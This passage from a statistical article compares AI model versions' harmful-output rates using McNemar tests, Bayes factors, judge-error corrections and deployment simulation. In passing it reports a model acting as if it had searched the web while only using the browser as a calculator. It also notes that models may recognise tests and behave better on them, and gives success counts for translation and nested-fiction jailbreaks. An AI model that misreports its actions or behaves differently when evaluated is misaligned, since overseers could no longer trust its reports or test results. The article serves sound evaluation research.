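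| GPT-5.4, MM-SafetyBench | 113 | 71 | 0.002 | BF10 = 11 |
| GPT-5.4, VLSBench | 201 | 141 | 0.001 | BF10 = 13 |

For Kimi-K2.5 on VLSBench, the difference is statistically significant, but the Bayes factor slightly favours no difference. This is the Jeffreys–Lindley effect again, with the number of discordant pairs in place of the number of prompts. For 428 discordant pairs, BF10 exceeds 3 only when the p-value is below about 0.005, and exceeds 10 only when the p-value is below about 0.0014.

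The published counts for Qwen3-VL on VLSBench imply that tools raised the failure rate by 4.5 percentage points, but the main results of Takehi and colleagues give a rise of 16 points, so the two figures can't both describe the same responses. The general finding that tools raise the failure rate is more reliable than the figures in any single row, because the rate rose for every model and test set.

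### How many prompts pairing saves

The saving depends on how often the two models disagree. If a share s of prompts is discordant and the true rates differ by d, a two-sided 5% McNemar test with 80% power needs

n = [1.96·√s + 0.84·√(s − d²)]² / d²

shared prompts. For true rates of 2% and 5%, d is 0.03, and the share of discordant prompts can't be lower than 3%.

| Discordant prompts | Shared prompts needed |
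|---|---|
| 3% (the new model also fails wherever the old one did) | 260 |
| 4% | 347 |
| 5% | 434 |
| 6.8% (failures unrelated) | 591 |

The figure in the last row is almost the same as the 588 prompts per model needed for separate samples. At 4%, pairing requires about 240 fewer prompts per model. An evaluator who collected 347 shared prompts but analysed them as separate samples would have only about 60% power, and the false-positive rate would fall to about 1%.

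Normal approximations are rough with 347 prompts, which yield only about 14 discordant pairs. Summing the exact probabilities compares the methods more fairly at this sample size, assuming that 4% of prompts are discordant whether or not the rates differ.

| Rule | Power, 2% against 5% | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact McNemar test, p < 0.05 | 78% | 2.6% |
| Paired BF10 above 3 | 84% | 3.8% |
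| McNemar z-test, p < 0.05 | 85% | 4.6% |

The Bayes factor detects slightly more differences than the exact test, but only because it accepts more false positives. With 15 or fewer discordant pairs, it flags exactly the same results as the McNemar z-test. Switching from Fisher's test on separate samples to the paired Bayes factor would greatly reduce the amount of data needed, but switching to the paired z-test would reduce it just as much.

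Sharing prompts also reduces the number of responses needed when there are several candidates. In their prompt-rewriting experiment, Wang and colleagues compared all eight candidates with the same set of responses from the current version, so each question took nine responses instead of 16. But if that set is unusually good or bad by chance, it affects all eight comparisons.

### What one response per prompt misses

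Some discordant pairs come from randomness in the responses and would appear even if an evaluator ran the same model twice. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured this randomness for three upgrades among GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They sent each model 900 questions on knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, 50 times each. The questions don't test safety, but the study is a rare comparison of real model versions with enough repetition to show which prompts' results changed.

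For every question, Xu and Wu compared the two versions' 50 responses with Fisher's test, limited the expected share of false discoveries to 5%, and required a change of at least 20 percentage points. Every combination of upgrade and test set contained both reliable improvements and reliable regressions. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, for instance, the average score on the instruction test rose by 1.9 points, although performance became reliably worse on 8.3% of its prompts. When they shuffled the version labels, the procedure almost never detected a change.

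They then drew one response per model for each question, as in an ordinary evaluation. The two test sets below show how a single pass can produce misleading results with both methods.

| Upgrade and test set | Only the new model failed | Only the old model failed | Exact McNemar p | Bayes factor | Change in average score over 50 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 to Sol, instructions (300 prompts) | 47 | 25 | 0.013 | BF10 = 4.2 | −3.9 points |
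| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, knowledge (500 prompts) | 20 | 27 | 0.38 | BF01 = 3.3 | +2.3 points |

In the first row, both methods correctly detect a deterioration, but the single-pass estimate is 7.3 points, almost twice the average over 50 responses. In the second, the p-value merely fails to show a difference, while the Bayes factor gives moderate evidence against one. With 25,000 responses per model, sampling error in the measured change is at most about half a point, so the 2.3-point rise on these questions is real. The Bayes factor is misleading here because its uniform prior puts most of its weight on more lopsided splits than a change this small produces.

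A single pass is even less reliable for individual prompts. Across all nine comparisons, it showed 175 changes from a correct answer to an incorrect one, but only 87 of these were reliable regressions over 50 responses. It missed another 115 reliable regressions. Even where the 50 responses showed practically no change, single responses disagreed 2.7% of the time. This noise raises the share of discordant pairs and reduces the saving from pairing.

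Fifty responses per prompt is still a small sample. A rise from 0/50 to 10/50 failures gives a Fisher p-value of 0.001 and a uniform-prior BF10 of 65, but a rise from 15/50 to 25/50 gives a p-value of 0.066 and a BF10 of 1.9. The evaluator also has to allow for testing hundreds of prompts. Xu and Wu do so by adjusting the p-values. A Bayesian can do so through the prior odds. If one prompt in ten has changed, a prompt with a BF10 of 10 has only a 53% chance of being one of them.

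### What judge errors cost

Neither McNemar's test nor its Bayes factor allows for a wrong label. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If the true harmful-output rate is θ, the rate the judge reports is

0.90·θ + 0.02·(1 − θ)

True rates of 2% and 5% then become reported rates of 3.76% and 6.4%. The gap shrinks from 3 percentage points to 2.64, and the variance of each count rises because the judge adds false failures. With the reported rates, the usual formula for separate samples requires 1,085 prompts per model instead of 588.

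| Judge | Reported rates | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 2.0% and 5.0% | 588 |
| Misses 10% of harmful responses | 1.8% and 4.5% | 656 |
| Wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses | 4.0% and 6.9% | 932 |
| Both errors | 3.8% and 6.4% | 1,085 |
| Misses 10%, wrongly flags 5% | 6.7% and 9.3% | 1,771 |

False alarms reduce power more than missed failures do, because almost all responses are harmless. When the judge makes both kinds of error, more than half of the old model's reported failures are false alarms, and a test on the original 588 prompts has 54% power instead of 80%. The Bayes factor also loses sensitivity, because it is calculated from the same reported counts.

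People can correct some of the judge's errors with little work by checking every response it flags. If they make no mistakes, the only errors left are the harmful responses the judge failed to flag, and 656 prompts per model are enough. With that many prompts, the judge would flag about 67 responses in total, and checking them would reduce the number of prompts needed by 429 per model.

Agreement rates are a poor guide to the effects of judge error. The judge used by Takehi and colleagues, GPT-5.2, agreed with human annotators on 97 of 100 responses. This figure doesn't show whether the three disagreements were misses or false alarms, and with a sample of 100, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between about 91% and 99%. A judge with 97% agreement could be good enough to measure refusal failure rates of 30% but useless for rates of 0.3%.

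The choice of judge can matter far more than these examples suggest. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three models with 50 harmful requests, giving 150 cases per attack. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic.

| Scorer | Translation attack, successes in 150 | DeepInception (nested fiction), successes in 150 |
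|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase in the response | 144 (96.0%) | 99 (66.0%) |
| Trained classifier | 94 (62.7%) | 0 |
| Qwen3 with written scoring instructions | 4 (2.7%) | 56 (37.3%) |

The phrase matcher counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 final responses from one model to the translation attack and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. No scorer was always the strictest. The trained classifier counted far more translation attacks as successes than Qwen3 did, but no DeepInception attacks. They note that disagreement alone doesn't show which scorer is wrong.

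The choice of scorer also changes comparisons between models, and it matters more than the choice between a p-value and a Bayes factor. Under an attack that rewrites the request, the phrase matcher counted 49 successes in 50 against Vicuna and 50 in 50 against Qwen3-8B. The Qwen3 scorer counted 32 against Vicuna and 2 against Qwen3-8B. The phrase matcher's counts give a p-value of 1, while the Qwen3 scorer's counts give a uniform-prior BF10 of about a billion.

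False alarms matter more when each prompt is sampled repeatedly and a single success is enough to count. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses would, if its errors were independent, flag at least one of 25 harmless responses 40% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 unmodified harmful requests 100 times, and the Qwen3 scorer marked at least one response as a success for half of the requests. They reasonably warn that one refusal can conceal unsafe behaviour. However, a false-alarm rate of 0.7% per response could produce the same figure from a model that never complied.

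### When the judge treats the two versions differently

Judge errors that occur at the same rates on both models make a real difference harder to detect but don't create a false one. They can create a false difference when the error rates differ between the models, for example because the new version writes longer refusals or formats its answers differently.

Suppose both models have a true harmful-output rate of 2%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful responses from each. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of the old model's harmless responses and 4% of the new model's, the reported rates are 3.8% and 5.7%. With 5,000 prompts per model, a typical result has a p-value of about 0.000004 and a BF10 in the hundreds under a unit-information prior. Both methods detect a real difference in the labels, but it comes entirely from the judge's false positives. Using more prompts would strengthen the apparent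 evidence for the wrong conclusion that the models' harmful-output rates differ.

The bias can also hide an increase in the harmful-output rate. If the true rate rises from 2% to 5%, but the judge catches only 75% of the new model's harmful responses and never flags a harmless one, the reported rates are 3.76% for the old model and 3.75% for the new one.

The choice of scorer can change how a model upgrade appears to perform, as it did for the upgrade from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. The instruction test has a strict scorer and a loose one that allows small formatting differences. Xu and Wu found that Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 with the strict scorer, but only 0.04 points lower with the loose one. Which result is relevant depends on the user, since a program that reads the model's output may fail on formatting that a person would ignore.

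If the error rates are known, the true rate can be recovered from the reported one:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (share of harmful responses caught − false-alarm rate)

The correction removes the bias but not the extra sampling noise, and it needs separate error rates for each version. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, take a Bayesian approach, using a limited set of human judgements to calibrate automated scores. They applied it when replacing the model behind a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million interactions a month, comparing candidate models on correctness, refusals and style.

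Unlike a Bayes factor on raw counts, a Bayesian model can include uncertainty about the judge in the comparison, though it can't eliminate it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a judge's false-alarm rate is 2% on one version and 4% on the other, people would have to label about 1,140 harmless responses from each version.

### Rates of a few per 100,000

Harmful output is much rarer in ordinary use than on test sets designed to provoke it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, estimated how often models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series would produce it in ordinary use. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated judge checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they applied the same judge to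 real conversations with the new model and compared the rates.

To turn counts into predicted rates, they used the mean of the posterior distribution under the Jeffreys prior, which for K failures in N conversations is

(K + 1/2)/(N + 1)

With the Jeffreys prior, a category with no failures in 100,000 conversations gets a predicted rate of 0.5 per 100,000 instead of zero. A uniform prior would give 1 per 100,000. After ten failures, the two estimates are 10.5 and 11 per 100,000, so they differ by only about 5%. The prior is used here for estimation, as Jeffreys intended, and the calculation involves no Bayes factor.

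Williams and colleagues preregistered significance tests. The first asked whether the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, and found no support for this (p = 0.66). The second compared the simulation with predictions from OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts. Its p-value was 0.006 before a correction that strengthened the rival method, and 0.047 afterwards. Because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes, they don't treat the final result as confirmatory. By the bound that Aust and colleagues quote, a p-value of 0.047 corresponds to a BF10 of at most 2.6, so a Bayes factor would also have been a reason for caution.

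The published predictions also allow a paired comparison of the two methods. In 13 cases, a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between versions. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of these cases and the difficult prompts in seven. In the five cases where the methods differed, only the simulation was right, which gives an exact McNemar p-value of 0.063 and a BF10 of 5.3. Three of those five cases concern extremism, for which the difficult prompts produced no unsafe output from any version and so predicted no direction. Over all 27 cases, the simulation alone was right in six and the difficult prompts alone in two, and the Bayes factor is almost exactly 1.

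Comparing very low rates requires very large samples. The table below shows the number of conversations needed per version for a two-sided 5% test with 80% power. The last two rows use the real rates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

| Change in rate per 100,000 | Conversations per version |
|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 235,000 |
| 17.8 to 39.0 (hate) | 99,000 |
| 56.0 to 63.4 (harassment) | 1.7 million |

At this scale the choice of prior can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the old model fails in 23 of 235,000 conversations and the new one in 47 of 235,000, which gives a p-value of 0.004. With separate uniform priors on the two rates, BF01 is about 180, apparently overwhelming evidence that the failure rate didn't change. With a uniform prior on how the 70 failures split between the models, BF10 is 9.3, which favors a difference. The second prior is much more reasonable for failures this rare.

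Williams and colleagues calculated the lowest rate at which they could expect to notice a kind of misbehaviour nobody had anticipated. They assumed that their audit would recognise any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. A kind with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would appear 20 times on average and have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They allowed for up to ten such kinds, which brings the total risk of missing one to 5%. The calculation depends on the assumption about the audit, which they support with one past success.

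Other errors were often larger than sampling error. In one misbehaviour, the model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The rate after GPT-5.4's release was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the predicted 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They also found that the median change in a category's rate within one model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next. An evaluator who compares last month's conversations with the old model to this month's with the new one may therefore mistake a change in users' behaviour for a change in the model, whichever statistical method they use.

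Running both versions on the same conversation openings removes this particular confusion. It also makes the conversations look less like tests. GPT-5.2 produced the conversations, and separate runs of it then classified them as tests or real use. They labelled 99% to 100% of conventional evaluation conversations as tests, compared with 5% of real ones. If a new version recognises tests more often than its predecessor and behaves better when it does, its harmful-output rate will fall on the test set but not in real use.

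### What developers and evaluators publish

Test scores and real rates can diverge. Williams and colleagues collected the shares of unsafe outputs on difficult prompts from OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents that accompany its releases.

| Hateful output | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses to difficult prompts | 15.9% | 2.1% | 5.7% |
| Rate in real use, per 100,000 replies | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |

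GPT-5.4 looks much safer than GPT-5.1 on the difficult prompts, but their harmful-output rates in real use were almost the same. A small p-value or a large Bayes factor for the first row would have correctly indicated a difference on the test set, but would have been misleading about deployment.

Some published reports compare models in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 summarises Mythos 5.1's results on its standard safety evaluations as "mixed" compared with those of Mythos 5. Chance would also produce a mixture of small gains and losses if nothing had changed, so readers need the underlying counts to interpret such a summary.

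Public trackers make models easier to compare, but they often show single percentages first. The home page of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, two OpenAI models released together, and chemical-misuse break rates of 1.4% and 2.3%, all without error ranges. Detecting the difference in cheating rates with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 16,400 independent runs per model, and detecting the difference in chemical-misuse rates would take about 3,500.

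A large number of attempts can make a rate look more precise than it is. In a public contest in November 2026, Gray Swan recorded 157,308 successful attacks in 5.7 million attempts. Those attempts came from 4,508 people, of whom only 1,179 succeeded. If the results of two attempts by the same person had a correlation of 0.05, the 5.7 million attempts would give about as much information as 89,000 independent ones. Contestants also adapt their attacks to each model, so there are no shared prompts to pair.

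Composite scores can also hide changes in a model's behavior. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones, giving refusals more weight. Including compliance prevents a model from getting the top score by refusing everything. But if refusals counted twice as much, an update that raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points on harmful requests and 6 points on harmless ones would leave the score unchanged. To find out what an update did, an evaluator should test the two rates separately.

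Individual responses are the most useful data for comparing versions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page has results for 81 models on the same 450 prompts, a mix of unsafe requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page does the same for 400 harmful requests. Because the responses to each prompt are available, anyone can count the discordant pairs for two versions and calculate both McNemar's test and its Bayes factor. To distinguish rates of 2% and 5%, 400 prompts are enough for 80% power if the models disagree on no more than about 4.6% of them. The page's HarmBench scores aren't interchangeable with those from the original HarmBench, which wrapped the requests in 16 kinds of attack and used a different judge.
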